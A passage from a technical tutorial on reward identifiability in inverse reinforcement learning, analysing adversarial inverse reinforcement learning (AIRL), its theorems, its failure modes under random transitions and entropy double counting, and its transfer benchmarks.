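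Many environments also have states that the agent can reach only at certain times. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) handles these states with a single matrix. It has a row for each combination of step, state and action that can occur, and its columns are for the unknowns, namely the rewards and the values at each step. For a 5 × 5 grid with 4 actions and 15 decisions, the matrix has at most 1,500 rows and 475 columns. The observer computes which changes to the unknowns keep all the equations satisfied, and checks whether these change the reward only by a constant. The computing time grows polynomially with the horizon, whereas the number of action sequences in the condition by Cao and colleagues grows exponentially and exceeds a billion in this example. If the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, the observer considers only changes to the reward that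 also depend only on the state. Shehab and colleagues also give a test for weak identifiability that works with random transitions, the case that Kim and colleagues left open.

In their grid, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighboring square or stays where it is. The test shows that the reward is identifiable from any start. If the agent can't stay in place, the reward is no longer identifiable, as we would expect from the alternating colors. The reward is also not identifiable when a wall forces an agent that starts in the bottom left corner to walk up the left column, and the undetermined rewards are those along this column.

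### What the observer has to know about the end

The agent must take the end into account. If the observer's recording stops after 20 steps but the agent expects to carry on, it chooses in the last recorded steps as it would in an endless task. Treating step 20 as the end would then give either a wrong reward or no reward that fits the agent's choices.

The observer also has to know g. If g is unknown, let w be any function of the state whose average over next states, from each state, is the same under every action. Adding w to g and w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') to the reward adds w to every V_t and leaves the choices unchanged. The endless task has the same ambiguity. The deadline helps only if the observer knows how the final states compare in value, for instance because nothing that happens after the deadline matters to the agent.

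Finally, the observer needs a separate estimate of the choice probabilities for each number of steps left. As Cao and colleagues note, this takes many complete episodes instead of one long record.

### If the reward can change over time

All of this depends on the reward being the same at every step. If it can vary, the observer can choose any value function for each of the L steps and find a reward that fits, which leaves nL free numbers instead of n.

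For state-only rewards, the changes w_t at different steps no longer constrain each other. Each w_t after the start must have the same average over next states under every action, but there are no further conditions two or three steps ahead. The observer again has to rely on the rank test, or on linking when transitions are deterministic, even though the end is known. In Example 1, the observer again cannot compare the reward of A with those of B and C.

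As in the earlier example with the 24-hour clock, even an environment that passes the rank test leaves a separate constant undetermined at each step. The rewards at the first step are completely undetermined, because the demonstrator makes no choice before them.

An observer may still have reason to believe that the reward changes rarely. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that explains the choices with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period as long as a constant reward fits, then starting a new one.

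The algorithm was tested on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 decisions and five changes in the reward, and the test was repeated with 10 different rewards. Given the exact choice probabilities, it found all five changes every time. It did equally well with estimates from 8 million episodes, but found only 3.5 changes on average with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. The grid has 1,250 combinations of step and square, each with its own choice probabilities to estimate. To allow for errors in these estimates, the algorithm accepts any reward that explains the estimated probabilities to within a margin. The margin is wider when there is less data, so a single reward can fit a longer period and the algorithm misses real changes.

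## Recovering the reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far need a table of transition probabilities and a system of equations with one unknown per state, which are impractical for a simulated robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced together with the linking condition, needs only recorded steps from the demonstrator and a learner that can act in the same environment. The observer trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's and then extracts the reward from the classifier. AIRL does not remove the ambiguity described earlier, so the environment still has to determine the reward.

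### A classifier with the policy built in

Write π_E for the demonstrator's policy and π for the learner's. For a step from s to s' by action a, the classifier outputs the probability that the step came from the demonstrator:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

The observer trains only f, since π is the learner's current policy and therefore known. The log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal f − log π. Subtracting log π corrects for the learner's current policy, since an action may be common in the learner's record only because that policy favors it.

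This formula comes from comparing whole trajectories. In the maximum-entropy model behind AIRL, the probability of a demonstrator's trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ f) times the product of its transition probabilities. The probability of a learner's trajectory is the product of the same transition probabilities and the learner's choice probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the observer doesn't need to know them. The log-odds are then a sum of f − log π over the steps.

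An earlier method classified whole trajectories in this way, but Fu and colleagues found its estimates too noisy to learn from. AIRL keeps only the term for a single step. Kang points out that reducing the trajectory classifier to one step would give a different classifier, because many different histories can lead to the same step. The single-step version is justified because it gives the right training signals under certain conditions.

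### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high for the demonstrator's steps and low for the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The average of −log π over the learner's choices is the entropy of its policy. Step 4 therefore maximizes f plus entropy with weight 1, which is the soft-optimal objective with λ = 1. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same objective for this step. If the demonstrator has a different known λ, the observer multiplies the recovered reward by that λ.

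If the classifier is optimal, the reward in step 3 is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the demonstrator takes a step to how often the learner does. The learner therefore gets a higher reward for steps it takes too rarely compared with the demonstrator, which pushes it towards the demonstrator's behavior.

A classifier trained in each round on only the learner's latest attempts can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by also training it on the learner's steps from the previous 20 rounds.

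### What f contains at the optimum

Suppose first that f can be any function of s and a. Let d_E(s) and d(s) be the shares of the demonstrator's and the learner's steps that start in state s. The best classifier against the current learner then has

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s)/d(s)].

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the second term is zero. Nothing then distinguishes the two records, so D = 1/2 for every step. By the formula for D, this means exp f = π_E, and so

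f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Researchers call this difference the soft advantage. An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains an unstructured classifier, which also ends at 1/2 everywhere and then gives no information about the reward. AIRL's classifier still gives some because its formula contains π, so f must equal log π_E for D to be 1/2.

As Kang notes, the observer could have learned this much by counting the demonstrator's choices. The reward log π_E(a|s) is also a poor one to use in other environments, because it belongs to the short-sighted agent of the first section, whose V is zero everywhere. Where an action leads makes no difference to that agent, so its optimal policy is π_E under any transitions.

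In the three-state ring, the demonstrator in B goes right 94 percent of the time because right leads to C. If the two directions swap, an agent trained on log π_E still goes right 94 percent of the time and ends up in A. Fu and colleagues saw this in their experiments. In several cases, the unrestricted version of AIRL learned rewards that encouraged an agent to copy the demonstrator's actions even when these no longer worked.

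### Splitting f into a reward and a value

To separate the reward from the rest of the advantage, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g should become the reward, and h should absorb the shaping. With this form, D = 1/2 requires g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = log π_E(a|s) for every possible step. When transitions are deterministic, these are the equations of the second section, with g in place of r and h in place of V. AIRL approaches a solution through training instead of solving them as a linear system.

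Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover a disentangled reward. By Definition 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, a reward r' is disentangled with respect to the true reward r and a set of possible transitions if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every member of that set. According to Theorem 5.1, which is meant to explain why a state-only g is enough, any state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy in a decomposable environment is disentangled. As we saw, the proof works only when transitions are deterministic or meet a similar condition.

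Theorem 5.1 is not about any particular algorithm. The result for AIRL is Theorem C.1, which relies on Lemma B.1. Suppose that all states are linked and that four functions satisfy

a(s) + b(s') = c(s) + d(s')

for every possible step from s to s'. The lemma states that a and c differ by a constant, and so do b and d. To prove it, rearrange the equation as a(s) − c(s) = d(s') − b(s'). The left side does not depend on s', so d − b has the same value at every state that can follow s. Links connect all the states, so d − b is the same everywhere, and a − c equals the same constant.

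Theorem C.1 assumes deterministic transitions, linked states and a state-only true reward. At the optimum f equals the advantage, so for every possible step

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Now apply the lemma with a = g − h, b = γh, c = r − V and d = γV. The functions γh and γV differ by a constant, so h = V + k for some number k. Substituting this into the equation gives

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k.

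Fu and colleagues state only that each function is correct up to a constant. Kang proves the same result in Proposition 3.8 and also shows that the two constants are related in the way we found earlier when we added a constant to V.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee needs five conditions, and Kang shows that the ambiguity can return if any of them fails:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
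- The function g depends only on the state. If g may also depend on the action, the observer can pick any h and still find a g that fits perfectly, just as any function could replace V in the first section.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- All states are linked, and the recorded steps include the moves that link them.
- Training reaches the optimum, with a learner that matches the demonstrator and a classifier flexible enough to output 1/2 everywhere.

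The discount must also be positive, as before.

Users of ready-made software may not see the full list of conditions. The documentation for econirl, a software package for inverse reinforcement learning, includes two pages on what AIRL recovers. *IRL Identification Boundaries* lists deterministic transitions among the conditions, but *Identification Boundary* states the guarantee under just two conditions, a state-only reward and linked states.

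The second page does describe how the learner's choices can drift towards uniform, however long training lasts, when the true reward depends on the action but g depends only on the state. It also reports a test with an action-dependent reward in which AIRL failed all eight numerical checks and the learned choice probabilities were 0.40 away from the correct ones in total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. It advises users to suspect the state-only assumption if this distance is still above 0.10 after 200 rounds and the classifier's loss stays above log 2. The log 2 threshold makes sense because a classifier that always outputs 1/2 has that loss. A higher loss means that f can't take the form needed to produce that output.

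The symptom does not always appear, however. According to the documentation, a state-only g cannot represent differences between actions, but h can represent some of them because actions lead to different states. The ring agent described earlier had action preferences that fit a state-only reward perfectly. AIRL would match its choices exactly and return the wrong reward.

The classifier's output also doesn't reveal when the linking condition fails, because it still reaches 1/2 everywhere. One example is the environment where S leads to A or B, which lead back to S, with γ = 0.9 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Gradient steps never move g and h in a direction that leaves f unchanged, because the classifier depends on them only through f. Any component they have in such a direction at the start therefore remains after training.

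If g and h are tables that start at zero, and training uses plain gradient steps with a single learning rate, the recovered rewards are about −0.75 in S, 0.72 in A and −1.28 in B. The difference between A and B is correct, but A's reward exceeds S's by 1.47 instead of 1, and different starting values would give different rewards.

### When training stops short

In theory, the learner eventually matches the demonstrator. In practice it may not, because the classifier and the learner train against each other. Kang lists the known problems of such training, including failure to converge and convergence to the wrong point. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in deterministic environments, training the classifier is equivalent to a standard maximum-entropy method if f is already the advantage for some reward. However, nothing guarantees that f is an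 advantage at any time during training.

We can work out how much an imperfect learner distorts the reward. Keep the other assumptions of Theorem C.1 and suppose that the classifier is the best possible one against the current learner. Then f contains the extra term log [d_E(s)/d(s)], which depends only on the state. The same lemma gives

h(s) = V(s) + k

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k + log [d_E(s)/d(s)].

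So h is already correct, and all the error is in g. If the learner visits a state half as often as the demonstrator does, g overstates the reward there by log 2 ≈ 0.69. Small errors in the learner's choices do less harm if they hardly affect which states it visits. If the learner never reaches a part of the environment, g has no upper limit there, because the classifier can label every step in that part as the demonstrator's.

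The observer can use this result to check a finished run by comparing how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state, which shows where to distrust g. In a small deterministic environment, the observer could also subtract the logarithm of the ratio of these visit frequencies from g.

### Which rewards survive every change

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse in their Theorem 5.2, which states that a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all transitions must depend only on the state. Their proof is the earlier example, in which rewards moved from A and B onto the actions in S fail once the actions swap destinations. This one example does not show that every reward that depends on a or s' must fail, and taken literally the theorem is false.

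The counterexample is potential shaping, which Fu and colleagues describe in the same paper. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on s', but the resulting reward is disentangled for all transitions because the shaping term is computed from the state the agent actually reaches.

AIRL's f is a reward of this kind. In the ring, f is −1.95 for the demonstrator's move from A to B, the action "right". If the observer stores this number under "A, right", an agent trained on it repeats the demonstrator's old actions after the directions swap. If the observer instead stores the formula g(A) + γh(B) − h(A) and replaces B with the state the agent actually enters, the agent behaves correctly. The two versions give the same reward for every step in the old environment.

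A narrower claim is true. If the true reward is state-only and r' depends on the state and action but not on the next state, then r' is also state-only. To see why, consider transitions under which all actions have the same effect. An agent with the true reward then picks its actions uniformly. An agent with r' must do so too, so r'(s,a) must be the same for every action.

Restricting g to states can leave out part of the reward the observer wants to learn. If the demonstrator dislikes an action itself, the true reward depends on actions, even though it is trivially disentangled with respect to itself.

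The claim also covers every possible change, while an observer usually cares about only a few. A reward that depends on actions because of shaping still works if the change does not alter the average of the shaping function over next states for each action. For example, a new wall in one corner of a warehouse may not affect those averages anywhere else.

### Random transitions

When an action can lead to several states, the classifier has a problem even before the question of linking arises. The demonstrator chooses a before s' is known, so log π_E(a|s) does not depend on s', but f does. For D to be 1/2 on every step, f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) would have to equal log π_E(a|s) for every next state that a can lead to.

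The function h would then need to have the same value at every possible outcome of an action. If two actions a and b in state s can lead to the same next state x, log π_E(a|s) and log π_E(b|s) would both equal g(s) + γh(x) − h(s), so the demonstrator would have to take the two actions equally often. On a grid where a robot can slip into any neighboring square, an exact optimum therefore exists only for a demonstrator that moves uniformly at random.

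Fu and colleagues recognize the difficulty and suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. With g = r and h = V, the average of f over next states is the advantage. But training scores the classifier on each step separately and gives no credit for being right on average, so it doesn't lead to this f.

For example, consider an environment with two states, X and Y. From either state, action a leads to X with probability 0.8 and to Y with probability 0.2, and action b reverses these probabilities. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the reward is slightly higher in X than in Y. The environment passes the rank test, so an observer who knows the transitions can recover the difference in reward.

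In AIRL, f depends only on the agent's state and next state. Landing in X suggests that the agent took action a, but sometimes it took b, so the best f for a transition into X is a mixture of the values for a and b. This undervalues X. The learner then visits X too rarely, which raises g(X) and partly compensates for the error.

For small rewards, we can solve for the point where the classifier and the learner are each optimal given the other. If the probability of reaching X is higher by q under a than under b, the recovered difference in reward is the true one multiplied by

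q²(1 + γ) / (1 + γq²).

| Probability that an action leads where intended | q | Share of the true reward difference that AIRL recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The learner's preference for a over b, measured in log-odds, shrinks by the same factor. In this case, the observer would at least notice that the learner behaves more randomly than the demonstrator. Rare slips have little effect, which may be why AIRL often works in nearly deterministic simulators.

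The earlier experiment with randomly drawn transitions seems to conflict with this, since AIRL recovered the true reward in environments that Theorem C.1 doesn't cover. These had 16 states and 4 actions, with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the others. Fu and colleagues show the match in a shaded diagram without giving a numerical error. A scaled-down copy of the true reward would have the same pattern, so it is hard to tell from the diagram how exact the match was.

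A natural repair is to replace h(s') with its average over next states. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proposes such a shaping term, computed with a learned model of the transitions, and bounds the loss in performance in terms of the model's errors. With the correct transitions, g = r and h = V satisfy all the equations, so an exact optimum exists. In the example with X and Y, AIRL would recover the whole difference. However, the observer has to estimate the transitions, which AIRL was designed to avoid.

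Kang stresses that this repair solves only one of two problems. With the average in place, the optimum gives

g(s) − r(s) = w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') for every action a,

where w = h − V. This is the equation behind the rank test, so g is correct up to a constant only if the environment passes that test. In the gamble at even odds, the repaired classifier would reach 1/2 everywhere and could still return a wrong reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large environments almost always determine the reward, but it relies on the same policy-averaged matrix as Zhang and colleagues, which cannot settle the matter.

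### Soft actor-critic or proximal policy optimization?

Step 4 of the loop allows any reinforcement learning algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice determines whether AIRL can recover a disentangled reward. They compare proximal policy optimization (PPO) with soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO improves the policy through small updates and, in its basic form, maximizes reward alone. SAC maximizes reward plus α times entropy and reuses old experience, so it needs fewer new environment steps.

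In their experiments, AIRL imitated the demonstrator faster and better with SAC than with PPO. But they claim that SAC cannot fully disentangle the reward, whereas PPO can under suitable conditions on the environment. They therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO and then using SAC to train an agent on it in the new environment.

Their Theorem 1 is supposed to prove the claim about SAC. It assumes that the true reward produces a demonstrator policy π* and that AIRL with SAC finds a reward r' whose Q-function differs from the true one by a function of the state. For the true reward, the proof uses the ordinary Bellman equation, without entropy. For r', it uses the soft one. Subtracting the two equations leaves, besides the usual shaping, the term

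γα Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π*(a'|s') log π*(a'|s').

Since this term depends on the old policy and the old transitions, Zhang and colleagues conclude that r' is entangled with them.

The term comes from the mismatch between the two equations. If the demonstrator also maximizes reward plus α times entropy, both equations contain −α log π*, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves only the shaping, the same expression Zhang and colleagues derive for PPO. So the theorem applies to a demonstrator without an entropy bonus and a learner with one, and it does not show that SAC fails for the soft-optimal demonstrators that AIRL assumes. In the imitation experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the demonstrators were SAC agents.

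The theorem has a problem even with the demonstrator it assumes, an agent that maximizes reward alone. When the set of actions is finite, such an agent takes the single best action wherever there is one, so log π* = 0 for that action and the extra term vanishes. A learner with an entropy bonus can't reproduce this policy exactly anyway, because the learner gives every action a positive probability.

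In arguing for PPO, they overlook the entropy already in AIRL's training reward. PPO receives f − log π, so it maximizes f plus entropy with weight 1 even without an entropy term of its own. That is the right objective for a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, SAC received the same reward, so its own entropy bonus raised the total weight on entropy to 1 + α.

At the intended optimum, D = 1/2 everywhere, so the training reward f − log π is zero at every step. PPO then leaves the policy unchanged, but SAC still adds its own entropy bonus, which favors uniform choices and so moves the learner away from the demonstrator.

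In the three-state ring, we can calculate where this ends by finding the point at which the classifier and the learner are each optimal given the other. We use α = 1, so the total weight is 2. The table gives rewards relative to A.

| State | Demonstrator goes right | Learner goes right | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
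| C | 0.29 | 0.37 | 4.61 | 5.02 |

The learner is too random and visits A more often than the demonstrator. The formula for an imperfect learner therefore gives a g that is too low at A, and B and C both look about 0.4 better than they are. The error is modest, and the three states keep their order. The error could be larger in larger environments, where extra randomness can take the learner to quite different places.

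The observer can keep SAC and avoid the double count by training it on f instead of f − log π and setting α = 1. SAC and PPO then optimize the same objective, and Theorem C.1 applies to both if training reaches the optimum. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their finding that rewards learned with SAC transferred worse may reflect the double count, other differences in how the algorithms train, or both.

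The problem can also occur with other algorithms. Many versions of PPO add a small entropy bonus. Fu and colleagues, who used a related algorithm, trust region policy optimization, list an entropy weight of 0.1 for three of their simulated robots and 1.0 for a point moving through a maze. They don't say whether this was in addition to the −log π in the reward. If it was, the total weights were 1.1 and 2, and the maze learner counted entropy twice, like the SAC learner in the ring.

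Removing entropy altogether doesn't work either. Zhang and colleagues tried AIRL with an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy, but the results varied widely between runs. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, because a deterministic learner explores little and its steps hardly overlap with the demonstrator's. AIRL's classifier also needs the probability π(a|s) of each action, which a deterministic policy doesn't provide in a useful form.

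## Checking the recovered reward in a changed environment

Wrong rewards can fit the demonstrator's choices as well as the true one does, so good imitation is not evidence that the reward has been identified. An observer who knows the true reward, as in a simulation, can compare it directly with the recovered one. Otherwise, the observer has to train a new agent on the recovered reward under different transitions and see how well the agent does.

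### Comparing with a known reward

At best, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant, and must remove that constant before comparing rewards. Fu and colleagues do this by shifting all the rewards to the same mean. The observer should not also rescale the rewards to match, because AIRL can shrink a reward when transitions are random, and rescaling would hide this.

In the environment where S leads to A or B and both lead back, AIRL recovered rewards of −0.75, 0.72 and −1.28 for S, A and B, while the true rewards were 0, 1 and −1. After subtracting the mean from each set of rewards, the error is −0.31 in S and 0.16 in both A and B. Apart from a constant, this error has the form w(s) − γw(next), so it comes from the environment. In a small environment, the observer can compute all such terms with the rank test and subtract the best-fitting one from the error. Any remaining error comes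 from training or from too little data.

The size of the error also limits the loss it can cause. Let e be the largest error minus the smallest. In any environment with the same states and no early exits, an agent trained on the recovered reward falls short of the best possible total by at most e/(1 − γ). With the best constant removed, the two rewards differ by at most e/2 per step, so their totals for any policy differ by at most e/(2(1 − γ)). The bound is twice this because the recovered reward can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the agent's policy by that amount. Here e is 0.47 and γ is 0.9, so the loss is at most 4.7.

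A retraining experiment tests only one change to the environment, so a wrong reward can pass one experiment and fail another. The table shows discounted totals, without the entropy bonus, for two changes to this environment.

| New choice for the agent | Plan | Total under the true reward | Total under the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in S or keep visiting A | Stay in S | 0 | −7.5 |
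| | Alternate between S and A | 4.74 | −0.54 |
| Stay in S or move between B and A for good | Stay in S | 0 | −7.5 |
| | Alternate between B and A, starting in B | −0.53 | −3.33 |

After the first change, the retrained agent correctly alternates between S and A. After the second, it should stay in S, but it leaves.

### Retraining in the original environment

Training a new agent from scratch on the recovered reward is a useful check even when the transitions stay the same. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward taken from the end of adversarial training may only help improve the last learner, which would make it hard to train a new agent with it.

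*f-IRL* reports this test for several simulated robots. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, agents trained on f-IRL's state-only rewards earned 1.02 times the demonstrator's score. The ratio was 0.96 for rewards from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and −0.03 for the reward from AIRL, although AIRL's own learner had reached 0.19. The test therefore revealed a training failure, but neither it nor good imitation can show that the environment determines the reward.

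A reward can also pass this check for a trivial reason when episodes end early. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding about Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. An agent that receives the same positive reward at every step until the episode ends, and zero afterwards, behaves as if it had learned the task. Many programs fix the reward after the end at zero, and some network designs force the learned reward to be positive before then. A program that does both can do well on Hopper whatever it learns from the demonstrations. AIRL's training data leave out the state after the end, so its classifier can't learn a reward for that state.

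The *Primer* recommends comparing algorithms on tasks with a fixed length. Another precaution is to train an agent on a constant reward. If it scores as well as the agent trained on the recovered reward, the score gives no information about the demonstrator.

### Random environments

Fu and colleagues ran the first transfer tests of AIRL in 2017. They began with environments of 16 states and 4 actions, small enough to store each function in a table and compute policies by soft value iteration, which solves the soft Bellman equations by repeated substitution. A poor reinforcement learning algorithm therefore could not have caused a failure.

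They describe the transition matrices as randomly drawn, which most likely means that each action leads to many states with random probabilities. The three comparisons per state then give 48 equations, and 15 independent ones are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. As we saw, random draws of this kind almost always give 15 independent equations, so only the classifier's problem with random transitions remains.

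The description would also fit matrices that assign each action a single next state at random. Theorem C.1 would then apply whenever all states are linked. But in about 23 percent of such environments, at least one state has no action leading into it, and the demonstrator's choices can't determine that state's reward.

After recovering the rewards, Fu and colleagues drew new transitions and computed new policies. The state-only reward performed as well as the true one. The action-dependent reward was only slightly better than choosing at random, as we would expect from a reward close to log π_E(a|s).

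### A moved wall and two disabled legs

The next two experiments use simulated bodies. In the first, a point mass must reach a target in a small maze. It has to go left around a wall during the demonstrations and right around it in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forward, and in the test its two front legs are shrunk and disabled.

Fu and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered rewards with trust region policy optimization and averaged the scores over five runs. They also transferred a policy from GAIL without retraining it. GAN-GCL is the earlier method that classifies whole trajectories. The maze scores for AIRL and for the true reward come from Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*, which collects published benchmark results, and the ant score for action-dependent AIRL comes from Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology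 (test)*.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, action-dependent reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, action-dependent reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL closes 98 percent of the gap between the transferred GAIL policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The action-dependent reward does about as badly as the transferred policy, because it encourages the agent to take the old path, which is now blocked.

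On the ant, state-only AIRL closes about half of the gap. The new agent turns to face forward and crawls on its two hind legs, whereas agents trained with the other methods don't move forward at all. The remaining half could come from errors in the reward or from a correct reward that is harder to learn from, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Fu and colleagues also measured imitation on an unmodified ant, where the three methods ranked in the reverse order. GAIL scored 1358.7, action-dependent AIRL 1238.6 and state-only AIRL 1089.3. An observer choosing a method by imitation score would have picked GAIL, which did worst of the three on the disabled ant.

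### Later transfer tests

*f-IRL* repeated the ant experiment in 2020 and reports scores of 141.1 for its own method and 145.5 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Both are slightly above AIRL's 130.3, but the comparison is weak because the AIRL score is very unlikely to be a new measurement. The scores for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm, and *f-IRL*'s own version of AIRL failed to imitate the ordinary ant at all. The score given for the GAIL policy, −29.9, is Fu and colleagues' maze score, not their ant score. Training on any of the three recovered rewards achieved less than half of the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

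Zhang and colleagues ran a wider set of tests in 2024, with five pairs of environments:

- a maze with the opening on the right, then one with the opening on the left
- the same first maze, then a more complicated one
- a different first maze, then the same complicated one
- the ant, then the ant with disabled legs
- the ant, then an ant with lengthened legs

The results are presented as learning curves over five runs, without a table of scores. In all five pairs, a new SAC agent trained on a reward that AIRL had learned with PPO performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Rewards that AIRL learned with SAC transferred poorly, possibly because of the double-counted entropy. The good results with PPO also held for rewards saved at several points late in training.

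Only the second and third pairs start from different mazes and end in the same one, and their scores are nearly equal. If part of the reward were undetermined and mattered in the last maze, we might expect the two starting mazes to produce different errors. The nearly equal scores are therefore mild evidence that the recovered rewards agree where it matters for reaching the target. Comparing the rewards directly, after removing the constant, would have been a stronger test.

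It is also unclear which reward they transferred. Their written procedure transfers the whole training signal, f − log π, instead of g. The shaping part of f is harmless if the program computes it from the state the agent actually enters. The −log π term is just an entropy bonus if π is the new agent's policy, but if π is the old learner's policy, the new agent gets extra reward for actions the old learner avoided.

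The newest simulation, in econirl's documentation page *AIRL*, uses an environment with 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward built from four features, so the observer has four unknowns instead of 16. With 24,000 observations, the total variation distance between the learned and true choice probabilities was 0.006. The normalized error was about 0.10 for the reward and 0.11 for the value function.

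The same simulation includes a change of transitions, but it does not test whether the reward transfers. According to econirl's *Counterfactuals*, the program keeps the policy that AIRL learned in the old environment and measures that policy's loss in the new one, which was 0.0038. A table of the demonstrator's choice frequencies would do about as well without any reward. According to the documentation, the loss is small partly because the best policy hardly changes.

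The reason *Counterfactuals* gives for not retraining is that AIRL identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. But *AIRL* claims identification up to a constant in this setting, which would make retraining valid. For a different algorithm, IQ-Learn, econirl's *Simulation Study* warns that passing the imitation and regret checks is not enough to interpret the recovered objects.

An observer without the true reward can still run AIRL several times from different random starting values. If the learners behave alike but their rewards differ by more than a constant, part of the reward is probably undetermined. Agreement between the rewards is weaker evidence that the reward is determined. For example, econirl adds a small penalty on the size of g and h, which pushes every run towards the same answer even where the demonstrations don't determine one.

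### When a state-only reward imitates badly

Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance even in the original environment. Fu and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations on four tasks.

| Task | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, action-dependent | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1089.3 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
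| Half-Cheetah | 891.9 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

On Half-Cheetah, the state-only version gets less than half the score of the action-dependent one. An obvious explanation is that the true reward penalizes the robot for effort, as rewards for simulated running often do, in which case no state-only reward is exactly right. Fu and colleagues don't say whether it includes such a penalty.

*f-IRL* learned state-only rewards from 1 to 16 demonstrations, and these rewards produced 93 to 98 percent of the demonstrator's score on Half-Cheetah. So a state-only reward can be good enough for this task, even if the true reward includes a small penalty for effort. AIRL's low score probably reflects its training instead, although the two studies used very different demonstrators, with scores of about 1,800 and 12,400.

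Results from other attempts to imitate with AIRL also conflict. In *f-IRL*, AIRL reached 19 percent of the demonstrator's score on Half-Cheetah and at most 1 percent on three other robots, even after heavy tuning. Zhang and colleagues got close to the demonstrator on four robots, including Half-Cheetah, using up to a million recorded steps and several policy updates per classifier update. A low imitation score is therefore a reason to test whether any state-only reward fits, but it doesn't show that none does.

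### Has anyone checked the benchmarks?

Fu and colleagues report no test of the linking condition for their environments, and neither does *f-IRL*. econirl's *Simulation Study* for AIRL describes its environment as designed to match the conditions of Fu and colleagues, but it also reports no linking or rank test. In a simulator, though, the observer can put a robot in any state, try different actions and record where each one leads.

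For smooth deterministic motion, this leads to a practical test. A function w is invisible only if w(next(s,a)) doesn't change when the action changes slightly. The observer can vary the force of each motor a little, record the direction in which the next state moves, and repeat this from many states that lead to the same next state. An invisible w must be flat in all these directions. If the directions together cover every dimension of the state, w can't vary there, and if this holds throughout a connected region, w is constant in it. If they never cover every dimension, a non-constant invisible w may exist.

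The robotic arm in *f-IRL* has two joints and two motors. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds, so from any given state the motors can move the next state in only two of four directions. If the simulator updates the speeds and then the angles, once per action, these two directions are the same from every state, and the arm fails in the same way as the puck on the circular track.

Taking several small simulator steps per action does not solve this for a puck on a frictionless track. Suppose the puck has position x and speed u, and the simulator takes five steps of 0.01 seconds under a constant acceleration a. The new speed is u + 0.05a and the new position is x + 0.05u + 0.0015a. The new position minus 0.03 times the new speed is x + 0.02u, which does not depend on a, so any function of this combination is invisible. More generally, some function is always invisible if the next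 state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and there are fewer motors than state dimensions.

In an arm, a motor's effect depends on the angles and speeds during the small steps, so the directions differ slightly from state to state and the arm may pass. But because the differences are small, the observer would need far more data to measure the affected part of the reward, as in the gamble with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

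### Choosing a change that can expose the error

The transfer experiments can't show whether the benchmarks meet the condition, because their changes may not affect the undetermined part of the reward. That part stays harmless if the change doesn't alter the average of w after any action. On the chessboard grid, for example, moving the walls doesn't matter, because each move still changes the color of the agent's square. An agent with a badly wrong reward for white squares would still find its way through the new maze.

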